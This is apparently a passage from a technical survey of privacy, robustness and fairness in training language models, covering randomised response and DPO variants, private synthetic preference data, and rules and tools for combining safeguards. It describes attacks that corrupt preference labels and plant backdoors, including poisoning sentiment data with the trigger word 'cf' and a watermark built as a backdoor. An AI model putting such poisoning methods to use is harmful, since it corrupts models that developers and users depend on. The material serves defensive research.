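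This creates a dilemma about who should flip the labels. If each rater's device does it, raters don't have to trust the developer with their choices, but a hostile rater can skip the flip and send whatever label does the most damage. If the developer does it after collecting the labels, hostile raters have less influence because they can act only before the flip, but the developer sees everyone's true choices.

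### What the joint analysis proves

Zhou and colleagues let the attacker see the whole dataset and change up to a fraction α of the labels, but not the prompts or answers. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and that the language model in DPO has a similarly simple form. Under these assumptions, training on comparisons with either a reward model or DPO becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Bounding the error in the estimated weights also bounds how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible.

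Let n be the number of comparisons. If they cover every direction in the space of features well, the bounds on the error are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- α + F/√n for tampering before the flip
- Fα + F/√n for tampering after the flip

With α = 5%, ε = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the two bounds are 0.07 and 0.13. With a million comparisons, they fall only to 0.05 and 0.11, because more data averages out the privacy noise but not the tampering. These figures are useful only for comparing the two cases, since the omitted constants can be large and one of them grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. If the comparisons cover the features less well, √α replaces α in the bounds, so corrupting 1% of the labels contributes 0.1 instead of 0.01.

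The name "robust DPO" is therefore somewhat misleading. The method is robust to random flips at a known rate, and its error from such flips disappears as n grows. Zhou and colleagues improve the known guarantee for this case, so that halving the error bound takes four times as many comparisons instead of sixteen. But if an attacker chooses which labels to change, a term that depends on α remains no matter how much data there is.

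In the analysis, DPO and training with a reward model also differ in which answers the comparisons must cover. If the developer uses a deliberately cautious estimate of the reward, the comparisons need to cover only the kinds of answers given by a good model and by a reference model. The bound for DPO requires them to cover the answers of every model that training could produce, which is usually much harder.

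These are all upper bounds on the error, so they don't prove that tampering after the flip must be worse for language models. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor F is unavoidable when coverage is good. They sketch an argument, and Zhou and another co-author had already proved it for the simpler problem of estimating an average. With weaker coverage, Zhou and colleagues suspect a better analysis could reduce the factor to √F, which is 1.47 at ε = 1.

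They also tested the effect on GPT2-large, a small early language model. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 financial questions, each with a low-risk answer marked as preferred and a high-risk answer marked as rejected. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied robust DPO to flipped labels. Another language model judged how often the result gave a better answer than the model from the imitation stage. Without tampering, robust DPO won 65.8% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.0% at ε = 0.1, while ordinary DPO won 60.4% and 55.4%. These were robust DPO's win rates with 10% of the labels corrupted:

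| Privacy budget | Tampering before the flip | Tampering after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| ε = 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The results agree with the theory, but the evidence is limited. The test set contained only about 170 questions, and at ε = 1 the win rate varied by about 5 percentage points between the five runs, so the difference at that setting could be due to chance. The difference at ε = 0.5 is more convincing. The experiment also corrupted labels at random instead of choosing the most damaging ones. Tampering before the flip did less harm because the flip sometimes reversed it. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of the final labels were wrong when the tampering came first and 44% when it came last.

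### Five designs and what they protect

A developer who wants to protect comparison data has to decide which parts of it are private and where to put the noise. The main designs differ as follows:

| Design | What it protects | Where the noise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response with robust DPO | The choice | The labels, before training |
| PrivDPO | The choice | The weight of each comparison in the loss |
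| DP-SGD applied to DPO | The prompt, both answers and the choice | Every gradient of the language model |
| Private reward model | The prompt, both answers and the choice | The training of the reward model |
| Private synthetic comparisons | The prompt, both answers and the choice | The models that choose between synthetic answers |

Label privacy is enough when only the rater's judgement is private, as when the prompts are public posts and a language model wrote the answers. It is not enough for the hospital, because patients' questions contain medical details.

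### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues observe that swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes the gradient of the DPO loss only along one line. Noise in other directions would add no privacy, so their method, PrivDPO, randomises only the size and sign of the push along that line. At ε = 1, it adds 0.582 to the push towards the preferred answer with a probability of 73%, and otherwise subtracts 1.582, which reverses the push. The push is unchanged on average.

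In practice, PrivDPO multiplies each comparison's loss by a random weight, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each comparison, as DP-SGD does. Each of those gradients would take up more than 100 GB of memory for a model with 32 billion parameters.

PrivDPO is the same procedure as robust DPO with randomised response, at least for a single pass through the data. In robust DPO at ε = 1, a rater who chose A pushes the model by 1.582 − p with a probability of 73% and by −0.582 − p otherwise, where p is the model's probability that A is preferred. The push without privacy is 1 − p, so the noise adds 0.582 or subtracts 1.582, as in PrivDPO. Jiang and colleagues compare PrivDPO with randomised response without robust DPO's correction for flipped labels, so their results show how much the correction helps, not that noise in the loss works better than noise in the labels.

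They trained three models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO won these shares of the comparisons:

| Opponent | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before DPO | 61.3% | 74.5% | 72.8% |
| DPO on flipped labels, uncorrected | 57.7% | 69.6% | 63.5% |
| DPO without privacy | 40.2% | 48.7% | 42.7% |

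The correction is worthwhile, and privacy reduces performance moderately. The method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which ranked 65.2% of the test pairs the same way the raters had at ε = 0.5. Most results come from a single training run, though Jiang and colleagues report that preliminary runs with other random seeds varied little.

They also point out that developers often train a model to imitate the preferred answers before applying DPO, which reveals those preferences however private the DPO stage is. Zhou and colleagues' experiment included such a stage, so its values of ε apply only to the DPO stage. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by training the model to imitate both answers in every pair equally.

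The remaining differences between the two methods are practical. Labels flipped once, at collection, can be used for any number of passes without further privacy loss. PrivDPO draws new noise in each pass, so three passes at ε = 0.5 use a privacy budget of 1.5. PrivDPO also requires the developer to see the true choices, but any tampering with the labels happens before the noise is added, when it has less effect.

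In both methods, the privacy budget applies to each comparison separately. A rater who makes 50 comparisons at ε = 0.5 has a total budget of 25, which hardly limits what an observer could learn about that rater's general views.

### Protecting the whole record

DP-SGD protects the prompt and answers as well as the rater's choice between them, but Jiang and colleagues found that it worked badly for DPO. Even with a generous privacy budget of ε = 16, Qwen2.5-3B ranked only 55% of test pairs the way the raters had, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long.

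*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reports more mixed results for DP-SGD. Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B on the same Anthropic dataset and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the preferred answers in the test set. The model won 37.0% of the time at ε = 2 and 38.7% without privacy. But when they trained Llama-3-8B on the OpenAssistant dataset, its win rate fell from 59.1% without privacy to 45.8% at ε = 4. DP-SGD can therefore preserve much of the benefit of preference training, but not reliably.

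Cho and Sun keep the noise out of the language model altogether. They train only the reward model with differential privacy, then use it to rank answers from the original language model. This ranking causes no further privacy loss, because it uses the reward model and not the private comparisons. (The prompts at this stage must not come from the private data, or the guarantee would not cover them.)

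This approach limits the damage that errors in the reward model can do. Suppose the chatbot writes four answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. If noise has made the scores meaningless, the user gets one of the four at random, which is no worse on average than the chatbot's usual answer. Noise in the language model's own parameters could make all of its answers worse. In Cho and Sun's synthetic experiments, their method much less often produced a model worse than the original. With Gemma-2B-IT on the Anthropic dataset, it also did better than existing private methods at every budget they tested. They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the ordinary statistical error, and that in some ranges of sample size and budget no method can do much better.

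### Private synthetic comparisons

Gao and Yang's own method, DPPrefSyn, uses the private comparisons to create artificial ones, which the developer can then use to train any number of models without further privacy loss. It has three stages:

1. For each private comparison, a public model turns the prompt with each answer into a list of numbers, and DPPrefSyn subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's. It then uses private algorithms to compress the differences to 20 numbers and sort them into five clusters of similar preferences.
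2. It trains a small reward model on each cluster with DP-SGD.
3. For each public prompt, a language model writes five answers. DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and that cluster's reward model chooses the best and the worst answer. These form a new comparison, unless their scores are too close.

The developer first trains a model to imitate the preferred answers and then applies DPO. With Pythia-2.8B, Gao and Yang obtained these win rates against the preferred answers in the test sets:

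| Dataset | Untrained | DP-SGD on real data, ε = 2 | Real data, no privacy | Synthetic data, ε = 2, imitation only | Synthetic data, ε = 2, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| Anthropic | 12.1% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| TL;DR summaries | 11.6% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 68.5% |

The private synthetic data did better than the real data used without privacy protection, which can't be due to the privacy method alone. Much of the advantage probably comes from the synthetic answers, which a capable chatbot wrote. On the Anthropic dataset, imitating these answers raised the win rate from 12.1% to 55.2%, and DPO added only about one percentage point. Removing the noise raised the final figure by one more point, to 57.5%, so on this dataset the result seems to depend little on how accurately DPPrefSyn learns the raters' preferences.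 DPO helped more on the TL;DR summaries, adding six points.

Which model wrote the answers mattered much more. When Gao and Yang trained Llama-3-8B on OpenAssistant at ε = 4, it won 60.3% of the time with answers by Qwen-3-4B but only 42.3% with answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is below the 45.8% that DP-SGD achieved on the real data. However, Gao and Yang report that their method kept its advantage when both methods used the same prompts or the same model to write the answers.

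The synthetic data also gave better protection against an actual membership inference attack. When Qwen-3-4B was trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4, the attack scored a random training comparison higher than a random unused one about 70% of the time. When the same model was trained on synthetic data with the same privacy budget, the attack did so 51% of the time, close to guessing.

### Whose preferences survive the noise

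Raters often disagree for good reasons. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues list differences between raters among the field's main difficulties. Private training could make small groups' preferences harder to learn, even when it treats every rater the same way.

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 5,000 raters are not fluent in English, and 90% of them prefer answers in short sentences. Without privacy, the hospital could estimate this share with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With randomised response, the standard error is 14 points at ε = 1 and 28 points at ε = 0.5. At 28 points, the hospital could hardly tell the preference from an even split. If 90% of the other 4,950 raters shared a preference, the standard error for that group at ε = 1 would be only 1.4 points. Correcting for the flip rate removes the bias for both groups, but only the large group has enough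 raters to average out the noise.

Small groups are also more exposed to tampering. At ε = 1, an attacker who changes 20 of the 50 labels after the flip lowers the estimate from 90% to about 3%. Those 20 labels are 0.4% of the total. Changing 20 labels from the other raters instead would shift the estimate for their group by less than one percentage point.

Clipping in DP-SGD can also reduce a small group's influence. If the model has already learned to expect the majority's choice, a rater who disagrees pushes it much harder than one who agrees (0.9 instead of 0.1 in the earlier example). The disagreeing rater's gradient is therefore likely to be longer, and clipping will shorten it more. Methods that randomise only the choice don't need clipping, so they avoid this effect.

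DPPrefSyn gives each cluster its own reward model to preserve different preferences, and removing the clusters lowered the overall win rate. But it discards clusters with too few comparisons, because the privacy calculation needs a minimum cluster size. A small group's preferences could disappear with a discarded cluster or be outvoted by other raters in a larger one. The method also can't express a preference for a kind of answer that the language model never writes.

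The main experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Gao and Yang do not show whether any of this happens, because they report averages over all test prompts rather than results for separate groups of raters. A good average is weak evidence here, since a model could ignore 1% of raters with almost no drop in its average score. The concern therefore rests on calculations about the noise and on DP-SGD's effects on small groups in other tasks.

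A fairly simple direct test would be to train the same model with and without privacy protection, then check how often each version ranks new pairs of answers as the members of each group do. But the developer would need to know which group each rater belongs to, and raters may want to keep that private too.

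## One joint objective or separate safeguards

A hospital that wants its model to be private, hard to fool and fair can build all three protections into one training objective. It can instead take an existing safeguard for each risk and apply it unchanged before, during or after training.

### Three protections in one objective

Rizk (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Framework for Machine Learning Trustworthiness*, a master's thesis from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, takes the joint approach. The method, DP-RFL (differentially private, robust and fair learning), minimises the average over the training images of

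ℓ(θ; x, y) + w₁K(θ; x) + w₂F(θ)

K measures how much the predicted probabilities change when an attacker alters the image x. F is the largest gap between groups in how often they receive any one answer. DP-RFL protects privacy through the gradient rather than a separate term. It computes the gradient of the whole sum for each image, clips it and adds noise, as in DP-SGD. The fairness term would normally mix many people's records, so Rizk measures it on 512 images set aside as public data.

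Clipping limits the length of the whole sum, so giving one goal more weight can reduce the influence of the others. Suppose, ignoring fairness, that the gradients of ℓ and K for one image both have length 1 and are at right angles. With w₁ = 1, the combined gradient has length 1.41, and clipping to Rizk's norm of 1.2 leaves each part with length 0.85. With w₁ = 5, the combined length is 5.1, and clipping leaves 1.18 for robustness but only 0.24 for accuracy. The robustness part has grown by less than 40%, while the accuracy part has shrunk by almost three quarters and the noise is as large as before. Rizk also warns that raising w₁ too far makes the model useless, and therefore not robust either. The fairness gradient uses only public images, so DP-RFL could add it after clipping without weakening privacy, which would reduce this trade-off.

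Rizk tested the method on Colored MNIST, which has 50,000 training images of handwritten digits in red or green, and treated the colour as the sensitive attribute. Each training run had a privacy budget of ε = 2, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Ten DP-RFL models, with weights between 0.5 and 5, did worse than models from methods designed to cover the whole Pareto front. DP-RFL's lowest ordinary loss was about 1.60, compared with 1.55 for the others.

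Rizk concludes that those methods suit the problem better than fixed weights chosen in advance. But one of the better methods also used fixed weights, scaled to add up to 1. In DP-RFL, accuracy has a weight of 1 and the other two goals have at least 0.5 each, so accuracy never gets more than half of the total. The better method with fixed weights had no such limit, which may explain much of the difference. Some of the remaining methods adjust the weights during training by comparing each goal's gradient. This makes privacy harder to achieve, because using two noisy gradients of private data per step requires about 1.4 times as much noise in each as using only one, for the same ε.

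Rizk found that trade-offs involving robustness were significantly sharper than the one between accuracy, fairness and privacy. Without the robustness term, the model became more sensitive to altered images as training went on.

Enforcing fairness may reduce performance more on patient records than it did on digits. A digit's colour is unrelated to its shape, so a good classifier can ignore it. In the hospital's records, ethnicity may be related to both the measurements and the disease, so ignoring it is difficult and sometimes wrong.

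### A rule for combining separate safeguards

Duddu and colleagues surveyed earlier work on combining eight kinds of safeguard: privacy, fairness, resistance to evasion, resistance to poisoning, model watermarks, data watermarks, fingerprints and explanations. A model watermark is a hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise stolen copies of a model, while a data watermark shows that somebody trained on a dataset without permission. A fingerprint identifies copies from features the model already has. An explanation shows the user which inputs influenced a decision.

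They found that joint optimisation usually forces a trade-off between the protections and accuracy, which they say is why it has been hard to combine more than two protections this way. A method designed for one pair of protections, or for one type of model, also rarely works for another. They overlook Rizk's thesis when they state that no earlier work had combined more than two, although the sharp trade-offs in that thesis fit their explanation.

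The alternative is to place existing safeguards at different stages. A simple stage rule says that two safeguards are compatible exactly when they act at different stages. However, a later safeguard can undo an earlier one, and two safeguards at the same stage sometimes work well together. Duddu and colleagues therefore propose a rule called Def\Con, which consists of four questions, though no pair of safeguards needs more than three of them:

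1. Do both safeguards act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. Otherwise, go to question 3.
2. Does the later safeguard change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, expect a conflict, because it will probably overwrite the earlier one's changes. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing, expect no conflict.
3. Does the earlier safeguard rely on a weakness that attackers also use, such as a backdoor? If not, expect no conflict. If so, go to question 4.
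4. Does the later safeguard protect against that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, expect a conflict. Otherwise, expect none.

Suppose the hospital wants a way to prove that a stolen model is its own. It can plant a backdoor in its model by adding a small white square to 10% of the training scans and labeling those scans "healthy". A model that later calls almost any scan with the square "healthy" is probably a copy.

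It then trains with DP-SGD. The answer to question 1 is no, because the watermark acts before training and DP-SGD acts during it. The answer to question 3 is yes, because the watermark is a backdoor. The answer to question 4 is also yes, because DP-SGD limits the influence of unusual records, which weakens backdoors. The stage rule would have allowed the combination, but Def\Con predicts a conflict, which Szyller and Asokan had found in experiments in 2023.

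Now suppose the hospital trains with DP-SGD and afterwards tells each patient how much each measurement contributed to the decision. The safeguards act at different stages, and DP-SGD doesn't rely on any weakness, so Def\Con stops at question 3 and predicts no conflict. Earlier work found none either. The privacy guarantee still holds because the explanation depends only on the private model and the patient's own record. But some explanations show the training records that most influenced a decision, which would expose other patients directly. Def\Con would predict no conflict here too, because question 3 covers only DP-SGD.

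### How well the rule predicts conflicts

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with the stage rule on eight pairs that other researchers had already tested. They then tested 30 new pairs on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and UTKFace (faces). They counted a pair as a conflict if either safeguard became clearly less effective on either dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compatible pairs that a rule recognises and the share of conflicts that it recognises.

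| Pairs and rule | Compatible pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known pairs, stage rule | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Eight known pairs, Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 30 new pairs, stage rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| 30 new pairs, Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new pairs, Def\Con after tuning | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

The stage rule is a weak baseline. Calling every pair compatible would score 50%, which is higher than the stage rule scored on either set. The 90% also partly reflects fit, since Duddu and colleagues refined Def\Con using earlier work, so the 30 new pairs are a fairer test.

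On those pairs, Def\Con at first missed three of the eight conflicts. One of the three disappeared when the researchers tried 18 combinations of settings and found one that worked, which raised the score from 81% to 86%. In one of the two that remained, pruning (removing some of the parameters) to remove backdoors also destroyed much of the benefit of adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 46% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37% to 0% on UTKFace. Missed conflicts are the more dangerous kind of error because the hospital would believe it had a protection that no longer worked.

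All eight conflicts that Def\Con predicted correctly, three known and five new, involve a watermark. Among the safeguards tested, only watermarks rely on a weakness, so Def\Con would always predict that safeguards at different stages are compatible for a hospital that doesn't use a watermark. Def\Con is therefore useful for protecting ownership but adds little for a hospital concerned only with privacy, robustness and fairness.

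The tests also left out the ten pairs in which both safeguards act during training, such as DP-SGD with adversarial training or with a fairness penalty. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten because the second safeguard changes the whole model. That may well be right if the hospital trains for one goal and then retrains for the other. But a joint method such as RaCO-DP trains for both at every step, so the results provide little evidence on whether joint objectives work.

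Duddu and colleagues report that Def\Con can also find compatible sets of three safeguards, though none of the sets they tried included DP-SGD. The rule predicts only whether safeguards conflict, not how much protection or accuracy a combination will lose.

### Why safeguards have side effects

To answer question 4, the hospital needs to know a safeguard's side effects. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, conjecture that these side effects come from changes in overfitting and memorisation.

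Overfitting concerns the whole model, while memorisation concerns a single record. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan measure the memorisation of record i as

Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose the hospital trains many models with and without the record of a patient who has a very rare form of the disease. If 95% of the models trained with the record classify the patient correctly, but only 30% of those trained without it do, the memorisation score is 0.65. For a typical patient, the two figures might be 98% and 97%, which gives a score of 0.01. Memorisation can occur without much overfitting, as in models that generate text, which overfit little but can still repeat parts of their training data word for word.

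Memorisation would explain several effects of DP-SGD. DP-SGD limits each record's influence, which makes records harder to memorise and membership inference less successful. It also weakens backdoors and watermarks that the model can learn only by memorising a few odd records. But models often need to memorise rare cases to classify similar ones correctly, so accuracy falls most for unusual patients.

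Duddu, Szyller and Asokan also list factors that change the size of these effects. For example, a larger training set reduces overfitting, while a larger model generally memorises more. They used their account to predict two previously untested side effects and report that experiments confirmed both. The account helps in choosing which risks to test, but it can't replace the tests. Adversarial training, for instance, made membership inference easier on one dataset and harder on another.

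### Measuring side effects with Amulet

Amulet, the software library by Waheed and colleagues, measures the side effects of safeguards. It covers eight risks: evasion, poisoning, model theft, unfair treatment of groups and four kinds of attack on private information. The user applies a safeguard against one risk, then runs Amulet's tests for the others.

One experiment measured whether DP-SGD, which was designed for privacy, also protects a language model against backdoors. Waheed and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, to judge the sentiment of 67,349 short texts. They poisoned some of the texts by inserting a meaningless trigger word, "cf", and assigning a fixed label. For comparison, they tested ONION, a filter designed to remove words that look out of place. The table shows how often the trigger word made the model give the fixed label.

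| Poisoned texts | No safeguard | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

DP-SGD stopped the backdoor almost completely with 67 poisoned texts but was useless against 3,367. It limits each record's influence on the model, but thousands of records with the same trigger push the model in the same direction. ONION worked equally well at every poisoning level because it removed the trigger. ONION lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points, while DP-SGD with ε = 1 lowered it by up to 7.6.

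This result exposes a weakness in Def\Con's fourth question, which allows only a yes or no answer. DP-SGD protects against backdoors only when they are small. The hospital's watermark covers 10% of its scans, and in Amulet's experiment a backdoor in 5% of the texts survived almost intact. A large enough watermark might therefore survive private training, but Szyller and Asokan found a conflict in their image experiments, so the hospital would have to test its own watermark.

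Other side effects were small or hard to interpret. Adversarial training made no consistent difference to attacks that infer a person's race or sex, but it did make some models easier to steal. On a dataset of face photographs, a stolen copy agreed with the original model 88% of the time after the weakest adversarial training and almost 100% after the strongest. But the original's accuracy fell from 81% to 66% as the training got stronger, so the closer copy was of a much worse model. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the strength and even the direction of side effects depend on the dataset, the model and the settings.

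Amulet can't yet combine two safeguards that both act during training, such as DP-SGD and adversarial training, so it can't test the combinations that Def\Con's evaluation left out.

### What a joint objective can gain

With a joint objective, a later requirement can change which model is chosen. Suppose the hospital can base its decisions on one of two blood tests. Test A is right for 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, and test B is right for 85% of each group. Four fifths of the patients belong to group 0, so test A is right 86% of the time overall and test B 85%.

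Training for accuracy alone selects test A. Suppose the hospital then requires the groups' accuracy to differ by at most 5 percentage points. A safeguard that can only overturn finished decisions at random has to lower group 0's accuracy from 90% to 75%, which reduces overall accuracy to 74%. If the objective had included the limit from the start, training would have selected test B, with an overall accuracy of 85%.

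A joint objective can do better than the separate safeguard here only because training can find a better alternative to test A. It also lets the hospital state the limit directly, and the multiplier then shows how strongly that limit constrains training. With separate safeguards, the hospital learns the final gap only after combining all the parts.

### What separate safeguards can gain

Separate safeguards are easier to replace. Suppose new attacks force the hospital to update its defence once a year for five years. If it retrains the model on the same records with ε = 1 each time, simple addition gives a total privacy budget of 6, including the original training. If it instead replaces a filter on incoming scans, and builds each filter without those records, the total stays at 1.

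Separate safeguards are also easier to check. The hospital can switch ONION off to see how much protection it adds, and a specialist in backdoors can examine it without understanding the fairness method. In DP-RFL, changing any weight changes the whole model, so the hospital would have to repeat every test. But as the pruning example shows, the hospital still has to test each separate protection again in the finished system.

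A safeguard applied before differential privacy could weaken the privacy guarantee. Duddu and colleagues say that combining differential privacy with other safeguards uses no additional budget, whether those safeguards come before or after it, but this is true only under certain conditions. Suppose a filter removes every scan that is more than 20 units brighter than the average, and 40 scans are just below that limit. Adding one very dark scan lowers the average slightly, and the filter now removes all 40. The two filtered datasets differ by 41 records, although the originals differed by one. If DP-SGD then guarantees ε = 1 for one filtered record, the guarantee for the patient with the dark scan could weaken to ε = 41.

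A filter that applies a fixed standard to each scan avoids this problem, because one patient's record can't affect how another's is handled. A safeguard added after training needs additional privacy budget if it uses the private records again. For example, adjusting each group's decision threshold using the patients' diagnoses would need its own budget.

### Requirements that cannot enter a loss

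Some requirements have to stay outside the objective whichever approach the hospital prefers. Differential privacy is one, because it restricts the training algorithm. This is why DP-RFL has no privacy term in its objective.

The loss also doesn't measure whether a hospital follows rules about access. Two identical models have the same loss even if one hospital encrypted its records during training and the other left them readable on a rented server. Nor does the loss depend on whether a hospital deletes ethnicity data after correcting a bias, or documents why it needed the data.

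Other requirements concern what happens after training. Duddu and colleagues say that explanations and fingerprints don't fit joint optimisation because they normally leave the model unchanged. This is slightly too strong for explanations, since their own survey includes methods that train a model so that its explanations stay reliable under attack. But even if the model's loss is low, the hospital still has to give patients explanations and somebody to appeal to.

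Finally, enforcing an absolute ban on some output requires a filter, as with harmful answers. If the hospital's chatbot must never state a dose above a fixed maximum, the filter has to recognise every way of writing a dose.
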